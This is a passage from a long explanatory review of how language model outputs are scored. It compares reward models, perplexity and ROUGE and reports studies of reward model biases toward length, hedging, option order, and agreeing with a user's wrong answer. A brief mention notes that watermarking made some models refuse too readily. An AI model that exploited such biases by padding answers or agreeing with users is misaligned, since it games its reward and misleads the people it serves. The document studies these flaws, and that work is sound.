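| CNN/DailyMail | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If starting perplexity made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five of eight against two of seven would still occur about 31% of the time. The news articles fit the hypothesis least well, because every run on them lost reward, including three with starting perplexities of 12.7, 16.2 and 18.8. SmolLM2-360M gained reward on Wikitext from a starting perplexity of 16.7 but lost it on news from 12.7.

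Haque and colleagues describe a steady decline in reward gain as starting perplexity rises. Over all fifteen runs, the rank correlation between the two is −0.55, which is moderate support. Without TinyStories it is −0.02, so the ten runs on news and Wikipedia show no relationship. In the five TinyStories runs, models with lower starting perplexity tended to gain more, but five runs is a small sample.

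The part of the hypothesis about the reward score could explain the news results if the reward models for news were poor. They may have been poor because a news article still makes some sense after its sentences are shuffled, while a story usually doesn't. But the tables don't include the reward models' accuracy on unseen pairs. Without it, the only evidence that a reward score was uninformative is that training on it failed, so the hypothesis can explain any result. A better test would vary the fluency of the starting model on one collection and measure the reward model's accuracy separately. Haque and colleagues present the threshold of 20 only as a rule of thumb for these collections and model sizes.

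### Reward-guided decoding in larger models

Other researchers have reported reward and perplexity together for models with 7 billion parameters or more, mostly in work on reward-guided decoding. The simplest version of this approach is best-of-N sampling. In reward-guided decoding, a reward model influences the choice of answer without changing the language model. Perplexity on reference text therefore stays the same, and the researchers report the perplexity of the output.

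Output perplexity often improves as the reward rises. AdaSearch, Quamar and colleagues' method, lowered perplexity on two tasks besides the harmful questions. In one, DeepSeek-7B continued film reviews, and the reward was a small classifier's score for positive sentiment. In the other, it solved school mathematics problems.

| Task and method | Reward score | Output perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Coherence |
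|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary sampling | 0.44 | 16.59 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Film reviews, best-of-N | 0.97 | 12.13 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Film reviews, AdaSearch (decay) | 0.99 | 12.03 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics, ordinary sampling | 0.11 | 12.94 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics, best-of-N | 0.31 | 11.77 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Mathematics, AdaSearch (decay) | 0.31 | 10.12 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

These results are compatible with the small-model runs because the perplexities measure different things, but they show that higher reward doesn't always come with worse perplexity. Here the high-scoring answers were easier for the scoring model to predict, perhaps because enthusiastic reviews use a lot of stock phrases. The answers were also slightly more repetitive, and on mathematics they were less coherent than with ordinary sampling, with coherence measured as the similarity between neighbouring sentences.

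On mathematics, best-of-N and AdaSearch had the same reward score, but their win rates against ordinary sampling, as judged by GPT-4.1, were 29% and 42%. Methods with equal reward scores can therefore differ in quality according to another judge.

In *STARS*, Quamar and colleagues divide the answer into segments and accept or reject each one according to its reward score. The first version of the paper, unlike the later one, also includes perplexities for DeepSeek-7B, with Gemma-2-9B as the scorer. On film reviews, STARS raised the reward from 0.45 to 0.79, while best-of-N raised it only to 0.49. Perplexity fell from 17.68 to 15.59 with STARS and to 14.58 with best-of-N, so STARS had a much higher reward but slightly worse perplexity. The best-of-N reward of 0.49 is hard to reconcile with the 0.97 it reached on the same task in *AdaSearch*. The difference in sample count, about 10 in one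 study and 30 in the other, seems too small to explain the gap.

One of the STARS examples also shows how little of output quality a sentiment reward measures. The prompt is the opening of a film review about a boy who thinks there is a zombie in his closet. The steered continuation praises the film as a book and ends with a rating of five stars out of five.

Perplexity doesn't always fall when a reward model guides generation. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) applies such guidance to a system that answers questions about images. Stronger guidance raised perplexity slightly at some settings, without a marked loss of fluency.

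### How far does a model have to move?

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) reports how far steering moves a model from its starting point. This is closely related to perplexity, which the paper doesn't report. The method, AISP, adds random noise to the model's internal representation just before it picks each token. It generates 32 answers this way, scores them with a reward model, and shifts the noise towards values that produced high-scoring answers. After 32 rounds, it returns the highest-scoring of the 1,024 answers.

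A KL divergence summed over a whole answer can be converted into a ratio of perplexities. For answers of $N$ tokens,

$$\frac{\text{perplexity of the steered answers under the starting model}}{\text{their perplexity under the steered model}} = \exp\left(\frac{\text{KL}}{N}\right)$$

Kanai and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens. The last column assumes answers reach this limit, and shorter answers would give higher ratios. The rewards are averages over 100 prompts, and λ and α control the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table also includes two older methods, RE-Control and ARGS. RE-Control trains a small network to guide the model's internal representations, and ARGS adds the reward to the score of each possible next token.

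| Method | KL divergence | Reward score | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control | 0.17 | −9.30 | 1.00 |
| AISP (λ = 10, α = 0.99) | 2.98 | −3.37 | 1.02 |
| AISP (λ = 0.3, α = 0.99) | 18.9 | −2.75 | 1.16 |
| AISP (λ = 1, α = 0.9999) | 19.3 | −2.12 | 1.16 |
| ARGS | 78.8 | −5.11 | 1.85 |
| AISP (λ = 0.3, α = 0.9999) | 90.6 | −2.13 | 2.03 |
| AISP (λ = 0.1, α = 0.9999) | 140.9 | −2.15 | 3.01 |

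AISP's reward did not improve beyond a divergence of about 19 from the starting model. At a divergence of 140.9, the reward was no higher, although the steered answers had three times the perplexity under the starting model that they had under the steered one. ARGS also moved the model a long way, but its reward was lower than that of AISP's most cautious setting. A large rise in perplexity therefore does not show that a method has raised the reward much.

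The same study shows that varied answers can still be poor, which matters for the SmolLM2 run whose vocabulary grew. With Gemma3-4B and a reward model called Eurus, ARGS produced the least repetitive answers of any method on one dataset, with a diversity of 0.949 out of 1. Its answers also had the lowest reward, −14.1, and little to do with the prompts. Their similarity to the prompt was 0.195, compared with 0.639 for best-of-N.

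Unlike Haque and colleagues, Kanai and colleagues also had a different model judge the results. They compared AISP with best-of-N in 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model, using 1,024 samples per prompt for each method. AISP had the higher average reward in all 12. GPT-4 preferred AISP's answers more often in nine, was evenly split in two and preferred best-of-N in one. In one of the even splits, the average reward was −2.86 for AISP and −3.08 for best-of-N, but GPT-4 chose each method 25% of the time and rated the rest as draws. Another judge may not detect small gains in average reward.

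### Choosing by perplexity instead

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) includes a test of whether it matters if a developer uses perplexity or reward to choose between answers. The choice would matter little if the two measured the same thing. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise AI-written text. One common type randomly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step and makes the green ones more likely. The division ignores meaning, so a word the model needs to refuse a dangerous request may be red. Watermarking made some models' answers less safe and made other models too ready to refuse.

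The researchers used best-of-N sampling to repair the damage from the watermark, and two samples were enough to repair most of it. Further samples helped less and less, with the total gain growing roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of samples. Keeping the answer with the lowest perplexity instead didn't significantly help.

The researchers also tested truthfulness and safety separately, which is better evidence for the reward score than a rise in the score itself. With two or four samples, the watermarked models were more truthful than the same models without a watermark. The result held with a second reward model.

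## Which of these scores agree with human judgement?

Reward models match people's choices between outputs better than ROUGE does, though a good reward model's preference still differs from the rater's on about one pair in four. Perplexity is at best weakly related to quality, and lower perplexity doesn't reliably mean better output.

### Perplexity and quality

Lower perplexity does not always mean better text. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that the text a language model finds most probable is often poor. A translation model's most probable output is often an empty string, and story-writing models produce dull, generic prose when the software searches for probable continuations. People tend to prefer the less probable text that random sampling produces.

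The most probable sequence can be a strange one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a trick. An ordinary sequence has about 60 heads and 40 tails. Under a model that gives heads a 60% probability, the 100 heads have a perplexity of 1.67 and the ordinary sequence has 1.96, so the sequence that looks less like real flips has the lower, and therefore better, perplexity.

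The information content of a text is its negative log-probability, and a model's entropy is the average information content of the texts it produces by random sampling. Meister and colleagues hypothesize that people find a text natural when its information content is close to the entropy, boring when it is far below, and hard to follow when it is far above.

One study compared human ratings of text with its information content, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives it. It used stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and news summaries from BART, generated with several methods of choosing the words. Five people rated each text, with 200 texts per method for each task. The information content of human-written stories and the best-rated machine-written ones clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated stories tended to be much more predictable. Texts within one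 standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher ratings than texts outside it. The same pattern appeared after dividing information content by length, which gives the log of perplexity.

The experiment is better evidence against very predictable text than against very surprising text. Several of the methods, such as beam search, search for probable text and none searches for improbable text, so most of the bad examples were too predictable. A text can also be close to the model's entropy without being good, because a model's random samples are usually close to its entropy even if the model writes nonsense.

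*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* contains a related test with 28 newer models. For passages by human writers, the rank correlation between perplexity and quality averaged 0.072, so less predictable passages scored very slightly higher. For the models' own continuations, it was 0.109. In 34% of the combinations of model and text collection, the quality of human passages rose with uncertainty and then fell, peaking on average 1.98 standard deviations above the mean uncertainty.

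This is weak evidence that good creative writing has an ideal level of uncertainty. The curve explained less than 1% more of the variation in quality than a straight line did. The 34% refers to the log of perplexity, and none of the combinations showed a significant peak for perplexity itself. The quality scores came from a reward model that other researchers had trained on writing experts' preferences, and no person rated these passages.

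Perplexity can also point the wrong way when a question has a right answer. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, sampled 100 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from the base and chat versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They then calculated the rank correlation between several scores and whether the answer was correct, pooling the answers to all the problems:

| Score for the answer | Base model | Chat model |
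|---|---|---|
| One over perplexity | 0.252 | −0.148 |
| Total probability | 0.338 | 0.493 |
| The model's own verdict on the answer | 0.483 | 0.474 |

The first score is one over perplexity, so its correlation of −0.148 means that the chat model's lower-perplexity answers were slightly less likely to be right. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to fluent, confident mistakes. Inverse perplexity and total probability use the same token probabilities and differ only in whether they adjust for length, yet their correlations for the chat model have opposite signs. The researchers raised total probability to the fourth power, which doesn't change the ranking. They think total probability does well mainly on easy problems, where the model is confident and usually right. On problems where fewer than half of the answers were right, its correlation fell to 0.154, and that of inverse perplexity was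 close to zero.

The third score came from asking the same model whether the answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. It was the most reliable on hard problems. These results cover one small model and one kind of task, but they suggest that a model's probabilities can measure quality better when the model is judging whether an answer is correct than when it is predicting the answer's words.

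### Reference overlap and quality

A high ROUGE score indicates a good summary only if the reference is good. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested the quality of reference summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. They collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and trained language models to raise its score. Because the reward model's zero point is arbitrary, they shifted its scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. A score above 0 is therefore higher than the average score of the references.

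People preferred the summaries of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the references. Part of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their win rate by about 5 percentage points, but the larger trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still beat the references about 65% of the time.

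ROUGE measures overlap with reference summaries, so it can't measure further improvement once a model writes better summaries than the references. A fall in ROUGE may even be a good sign. For CNN/DailyMail news articles, raters preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary.

Two summaries can have the same ROUGE score even when one leaves out details that the other includes. In one published example, a man asks for tips for his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach. The summary from the model that imitated references mentions the date and the beach. The summary from the model trained on human feedback adds that it is his first date, that they will cycle and that he is nervous. Each summary contains 11 of the reference's 21 words, so both have a ROUGE-1 of 0.52.

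Stiennon and colleagues also optimised some summaries for ROUGE and others for the reward score, and people preferred those optimised for the reward score. The reward model predicted people's choices better than ROUGE did. It had an advantage, because the people who judged the results were probably following the same instructions as those who had supplied its training data. But a measure that isn't fitted to human choices has the same disadvantage in any new project.

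Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, ran a larger comparison of training signals at the University of Maryland. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning to answer open-ended questions, using one of four rewards:

- ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference have in common, in the same order but not necessarily side by side.
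- BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in the answer and the reference, using a language model's internal representations.
- PrefBERT, a small network that the researchers trained on 19,000 rated answers to predict an answer's rating from the answer and a reference.
- GRM, a reward model with 3 billion parameters trained on preference pairs, which doesn't use a reference.

GPT-4 then rated the answers to about 3,300 test questions from 1 to 5:

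| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| Reinforcement learning, ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| Reinforcement learning, BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| Reinforcement learning, PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Reinforcement learning, GRM | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |

Training on either similarity measure made both models worse, while training on PrefBERT or GRM made both better. PrefBERT also compares the answer with a reference, so using a reference doesn't seem to be the problem. Fine-tuning on the references, which lowers their perplexity most directly, gave the 3B model its lowest rating and the 1.5B model its second lowest. Many of these references were casual Reddit replies, so a model that imitated them well would not necessarily give good answers.

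Human ratings differ from GPT-4's in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an unfinished draft of the same study by Liang, Li and colleagues. People gave the 3B starting model an average of 3.21, compared with 3.31 after training on ROUGE-L and 3.23 after training on BERTScore, so they didn't think either measure had made the model worse. They gave the model trained on GRM only 2.55, although GPT-4 had rated it highest of all the trained models. Its answers averaged 711 words, compared with 195 for the starting model, and people found them far too long.

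The draft gives an average human rating of 3.36 for the model trained on PrefBERT, which must be a mistake because its averages on the three question collections were 3.5, 3.55 and 3.6. By any of these figures, it did better than the other trained models. Human ratings and GPT-4 therefore both support ranking PrefBERT above ROUGE-L, but only GPT-4 supports ranking GRM above ROUGE-L.

The draft also gives an example of why word overlap makes a poor training signal. The prompt asks for a 66-word appeal to sign a petition to save *The Exorcist*. One answer is 688 words long and argues that the request makes no sense, and the other is a 58-word appeal. A person rated the first answer 1 and the second 4.

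| | 688-word answer | 58-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| GRM | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The researchers chose this example to show PrefBERT at its best, but the small gap in ROUGE-L is plausible for long answers in general. A good answer to an open-ended question can use almost any words, so good and bad answers both share little wording with the reference. Liang and colleagues report that the ROUGE-L reward hardly changed during training.

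### How often do reward models pick the answer people prefer?

Researchers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held out from training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher, and guessing would give 50%. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the arbitrary constant in that prompt's scores cancels out. Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores, so a reward model can have high accuracy even if its gaps don't predict how often raters choose each answer.

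*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public benchmark of this type. It has a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt, and its questions cover chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. It has 1,865 cases in six groups: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), every case outside the ties group has one chosen answer and three rejected ones, so guessing scores 25% on those cases.

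The change in format probably explains part of the 20-point drop. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer above any given rejected answer 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will score the chosen answer above all three rejected ones only 73% of the time (0.9³), a 17-point drop even if the questions are no harder. Real mistakes tend to be correlated, so the effect should be smaller, but accuracy on the two benchmarks still can't be compared directly.

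Accuracy also depends on whose preferences a model has to match. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can identify the answer that suits a particular user. Even the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, didn't exceed 76% accuracy in any domain. Larger reward models weren't always more accurate. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter version scored between 66% and 75%, depending on the domain, and its 20-billion-parameter version scored between 63% and 67%.

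Reward models can be less accurate on ordinary conversations than on benchmarks, which contain answers that researchers have selected. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models' judgements with people's votes on prompts from Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. One was the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The other was Arena's own, built on a 32-billion-parameter language model and trained on more than five million preference pairs. The comparison left out ties.

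| Type of prompt | Public reward model | Arena's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 57% | 74% |
| Mathematics | 71% | 88% |
| Specialist knowledge | 66% | 72% |
| Everyday requests | 60% | 74% |

The public model's 57% on coding isn't much better than chance. The samples were small, at 120 to 376 pairs for each type of prompt. For mathematics, which had the fewest, sampling error alone could move the public model's 71% by about 8 points in either direction. But Arena's model scored higher in all four rows, by at least 12 points in three of them. It had more parameters and more data, and it was probably trained on votes from the same site, so it may predict the preferences of Arena's users better than those of people in general.

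We shouldn't expect any reward model to reach 100% accuracy, because people disagree with each other. In Stiennon's study, pairs of researchers who had written the instructions together agreed on which summary was better only 73% of the time, and hired raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with Arena's, because the tasks differ and removing ties makes Arena's comparisons easier, but they suggest that an accuracy in the mid-70s can be close to the best possible when each pair of outputs has only one vote.

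### Does accuracy predict a better aligned model?

Developers mostly want reward models for training language models, a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They would therefore like a reward model's accuracy to predict the quality of the language model trained on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared the two, measuring the accuracy of leading reward models on RewardBench. Among the top reward models, the correlation was negative, with higher accuracy tending to go with a slightly worse language model.

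One possible reason is that the top reward models are so close in accuracy that the remaining differences reflect quirks of the benchmark. Another is that developers choose their data and settings to do well on a benchmark once it is popular. A third is that RewardBench borrowed many of its prompts from tests of finished chatbots, such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so it covers only some of the requests that a model is given in training.

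The same paper introduces a replacement, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It has 18,593 prompts and 113,836 answers, compared with 2,985 and 5,970 in RewardBench, and covers a wider range of human preferences. Its developers also checked it against the results of training runs. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected new prompts written by people instead of reusing those from chatbot tests. They report that a reward model's score on the benchmark is highly correlated with the performance of language models trained using that reward model.

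Reward model accuracy can predict training success, but the relationship depends on the benchmark and may weaken as developers optimise for that benchmark. Malik and colleagues note that progress on reward model benchmarks hasn't been matched by progress in practice. Simpler methods that train directly on preference pairs reportedly often work better than training with a reward model.

### Twenty-five ratings for every answer

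The studies above mostly test one kind of score at a time. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds on the same data. It used 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and 15 language model answers to each. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. For each of 500 pairs of answers, 25 people compared the two, giving another 12,500 judgements.

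The researchers compared the average human rating with three kinds of automatic score:

- the perplexity of the answer, given the request, under each of 56 language models
- the reward scores of six models that ranked near the top of RewardBench
- the ratings of four language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, which scored overall quality and, separately, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

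The researchers calculated the correlations on all the answers, on answers that people had rated similarly, and on answers that people disagreed about. All three kinds of score agreed with human ratings substantially less on the similarly rated answers and the disputed ones than on the full set. The same happened when people compared pairs of answers, and when the researchers selected the answers in other ways.

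The first of these tests puts reward scores at a further disadvantage because it pools answers to 50 requests, and the scores include a different arbitrary constant for each request. These constants don't affect the comparisons within pairs, but agreement fell there too, so they can't fully explain the drop.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models do worse on similar answers because they learn mainly from pairs with a clear difference in quality. But part of the drop would occur even if the scores were equally accurate on every answer. Suppose a score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated error. If quality has a standard deviation of $q$ and the error has a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation between score and quality is

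$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2 + e^2}}$$

With $q$ = 1 and $e$ = 2, the correlation is 0.45. Among answers of similar quality, $q$ might be 0.5. With the same error, the correlation then falls to 0.24 because the answers differ less in quality.

Disagreement among raters has a similar effect, because it makes their average rating less certain and so harder for any score to match. If raters split evenly between 1 and 5, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.4 points, compared with 0.1 if the ratings have a standard deviation of half a point. The sets of disputed answers were also small, at 15 to 120 answers (the top 2% to 16% of 750). The drop is real, but for these reasons it doesn't by itself show that the scores are less accurate on similar or disputed answers.

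Score differences between equally good answers matter in training, where most comparisons are between similar answers from the same model. If people rate two answers equally but a reward model scores one of them half a point higher, the best possible aligned model with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of that answer relative to the other by about 150. Jiang and colleagues also point out that a reward model that gives different scores to equally good answers trains the language model to favour one of them for no good reason.

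### Ranking models and ranking answers

A reward model that is often wrong about single answers can still rank whole language models well, because many of its mistakes average out over a large number of prompts. Suppose several language models answer the same $n$ prompts. Let $m$ be the standard deviation of their true average quality and $e$ the standard deviation of the reward model's error on a single answer. The reward model may also consistently favour some language models, for instance because it likes their style. Let $b$ be the standard deviation of that bias. If the three are unrelated, the correlation between the models' average reward scores and their true average quality is about

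$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + b^2 + e^2/n}}$$

With $m$ = 0.3, $e$ = 2, 300 prompts and no bias, the correlation is 0.93 for whole models and 0.45 for single answers. If the bias is as large as the real differences between the models ($b$ = 0.3), the correlation for whole models falls to 0.68, and even a million prompts would raise it only to 0.71. The same bias lowers the correlation for single answers only from 0.45 to 0.44. Agreement on single answers is therefore a poor way to detect that a reward model will rank whole models badly.

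*DualEval* ranked 18 language models by the average reward score of their answers to the same prompts, then compared the rankings with Arena's public leaderboards, which are based on people's votes. With Arena's own reward model, the rank correlations were 0.85 for coding, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.87 for specialist knowledge, but with a public reward model they were 0.43, 0.50 and 0.22.

The public reward model was worst at ranking language models on specialist knowledge, even though it picked the response people preferred 66% of the time there, compared with 57% on coding. Random mistakes would mostly have averaged out, since each ranking used more than 150 prompts. The public model's scores therefore probably differ from the preferences of Arena's users in consistent ways. The high correlations for Arena's reward model may be slightly inflated, because votes from the same site probably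 shaped both the reward model and the leaderboards.

Language models acting as judges have the same weakness. In the Maryland draft, GPT-4 and the human raters both ranked the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, first and the model fine-tuned on references last. But GPT-4 ranked the model trained on GRM second, while the human raters ranked it second to last. GPT-4 consistently rated that model's long answers highly, so a larger test would have given the same wrong ranking with more confidence.

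## What besides quality raises a reward score?

A reward model learns which answers people chose but not why, so any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answers can raise the score. Researchers have found that length, confident wording, agreement with the user, the order of options in a question, and resemblance to the writing of particular language models can affect the score.

### How length earns reward

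Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. The raters don't care about length and always choose the correct answer. In 70 of the pairs, the correct answer is also longer, perhaps because it includes an explanation.

If the longer answer wins 70% of the comparisons in the training data, a reward model that can measure length but can't check facts minimizes its loss by giving the longer answer a 70% chance of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The difference is the same when both answers are correct and one is just wordier.

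A reward model that has some ability to check facts still gives longer answers a bonus. If it also has a signal that points to the correct answer in 60% of pairs, with mistakes unrelated to length, the best scores add ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for seeming correct and 0.85 for being longer. A longer answer that seems wrong therefore scores 0.44 higher than a shorter one that seems correct. The length bonus becomes useless only if the reward model can always identify the correct answer.

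### Length, hedging, agreement and order

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models for such biases in *One Bias After Another*. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training method but start from different language models. One of these three led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth model is from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth, from 2023, uses an older network called DeBERTa and scored 26% on RewardBench 2, barely better than guessing.

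To test length, the researchers used school mathematics problems, because a solution stays correct whether it is short or long. A Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The first two columns of numbers give the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

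| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution wordy | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Agreed with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

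The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually picked the correct one when that solution was much longer. The four newer models were biased toward shorter solutions. Their developers had selected training data to stop length from earning reward, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect. A wordy correct solution may deserve a lower score than a concise one, but it shouldn't score below a wrong one.

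The direction of the length bias also depends on the answers. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt affects them. Among 64 answers to the same general request, the average correlation was much weaker, between −0.06 and 0.17.

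*PIKA* (2025) reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 between answer length and reward score, across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. Its reward model picked the longest answer for 30.8% of the prompts. *PIKA* presents this as a sign that length isn't the dominant factor, which seems right, but random picking would have chosen the longest answer for only 20%.

To test the effect of hedging, the researchers began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four collections covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

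A small penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable, since a direct answer is more useful. But a wrong answer should score higher with a warning than without one, and in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set it usually scored lower. The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly and 98.6% when it hadn't.

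To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so that uncertainty about the answer couldn't explain agreement with a wrong one. The reward models still favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The DeBERTa model agreed with correct suggestions 60% of the time, so its agreement depended little on whether the user was right.

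The order of answer options matters too. When a question ended with a sentence listing four possible answers, the DeBERTa model was more accurate if the correct answer came last, and the other four models were more accurate if it came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the difference in accuracy was 24 points on mathematics questions but under 4 on the other three collections, so a developer could easily miss it by testing only on other subjects.

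### Resemblance to a particular language model

Reward scores are also related to how typical an answer is of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measure this with the same token probabilities that give perplexity. For a language model $m$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, they calculate

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes in } y}\sum_{t}\ln P_m(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

This is the negative log of the answer's perplexity under model $m$, averaged over bytes instead of tokens. A byte is one letter in plain English text, and using bytes avoids the effect of different tokenisers.

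By itself, $s_m$ would mostly measure how ordinary the wording is, because every language model finds a bland answer fairly predictable. The researchers therefore subtract the median of the same quantity over the other language models in their set:

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median of } s_k \text{ over the other models } k$$

A positive value means that model $m$ predicts the answer better than the other models typically do. These invented figures show how the measure differs from perplexity:

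| Answer | $s_m$ | Median for the other models | $\Delta s_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland reply | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Ordinary reply in model $m$'s style | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Unusual reply in model $m$'s style | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |

The unusual reply has the highest perplexity under model $m$, but it is also the reply most typical of $m$ compared with the other models.

The researchers applied this to 4,800 answers from 24 language models, one chosen and one rejected for each of 2,400 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They calculated $\Delta s_m$ for ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, then computed its rank correlation with each reward model's scores. A positive correlation means that the reward model tends to give higher scores to answers typical of the language model in that row.

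| Language model | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.18 |
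| Llama-2-7B | 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.23 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Sampling error is about ±0.02 to 0.03, so many of the correlations are clearly different from zero, but most are small. The square of a rank correlation is roughly the share of variation in reward ranks associated with style. It is about 1% for a typical entry and 14% for the largest, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and the style of Qwen2.5-7B.

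All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B. Answers typical of the two Llama 2 chat models scored higher with DeBERTa but lower with all three Skywork models. The correlations persisted when the researchers changed the set of language models, averaged over tokens or characters instead of bytes, or used an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation.

Fein and colleagues warn that a language model may receive inflated scores from a reward model that favours the style of its own base model. The table gives only weak support for this. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which starts from Qwen3-0.6B, has a correlation of −0.05 with that model's style. The two Llama-based reward models have correlations of 0.11 and 0.19 with the style of Llama-3.1-8B, but Skywork-Qwen-8B has a similar one, at 0.17.

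The correlations also don't prove that style itself raises the reward score. Qwen2.5-7B may predict good answers better than the other models, in which case quality would produce the same correlation. The researchers also pooled answers to different prompts. If a reward model scores answers to coding prompts higher, and Qwen2.5-7B is relatively good at predicting code, a correlation will appear even if style never affects how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. Calculating the correlations within each prompt would test this.

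If the effect holds within prompts, training with Skywork-Llama-8B should shift answers towards text that Qwen2.5-7B predicts relatively well and Llama 2 chat models predict relatively badly. Output perplexity could then fall when measured with Qwen2.5-7B and rise when measured with a Llama 2 chat model.

### Scoring every one-word answer

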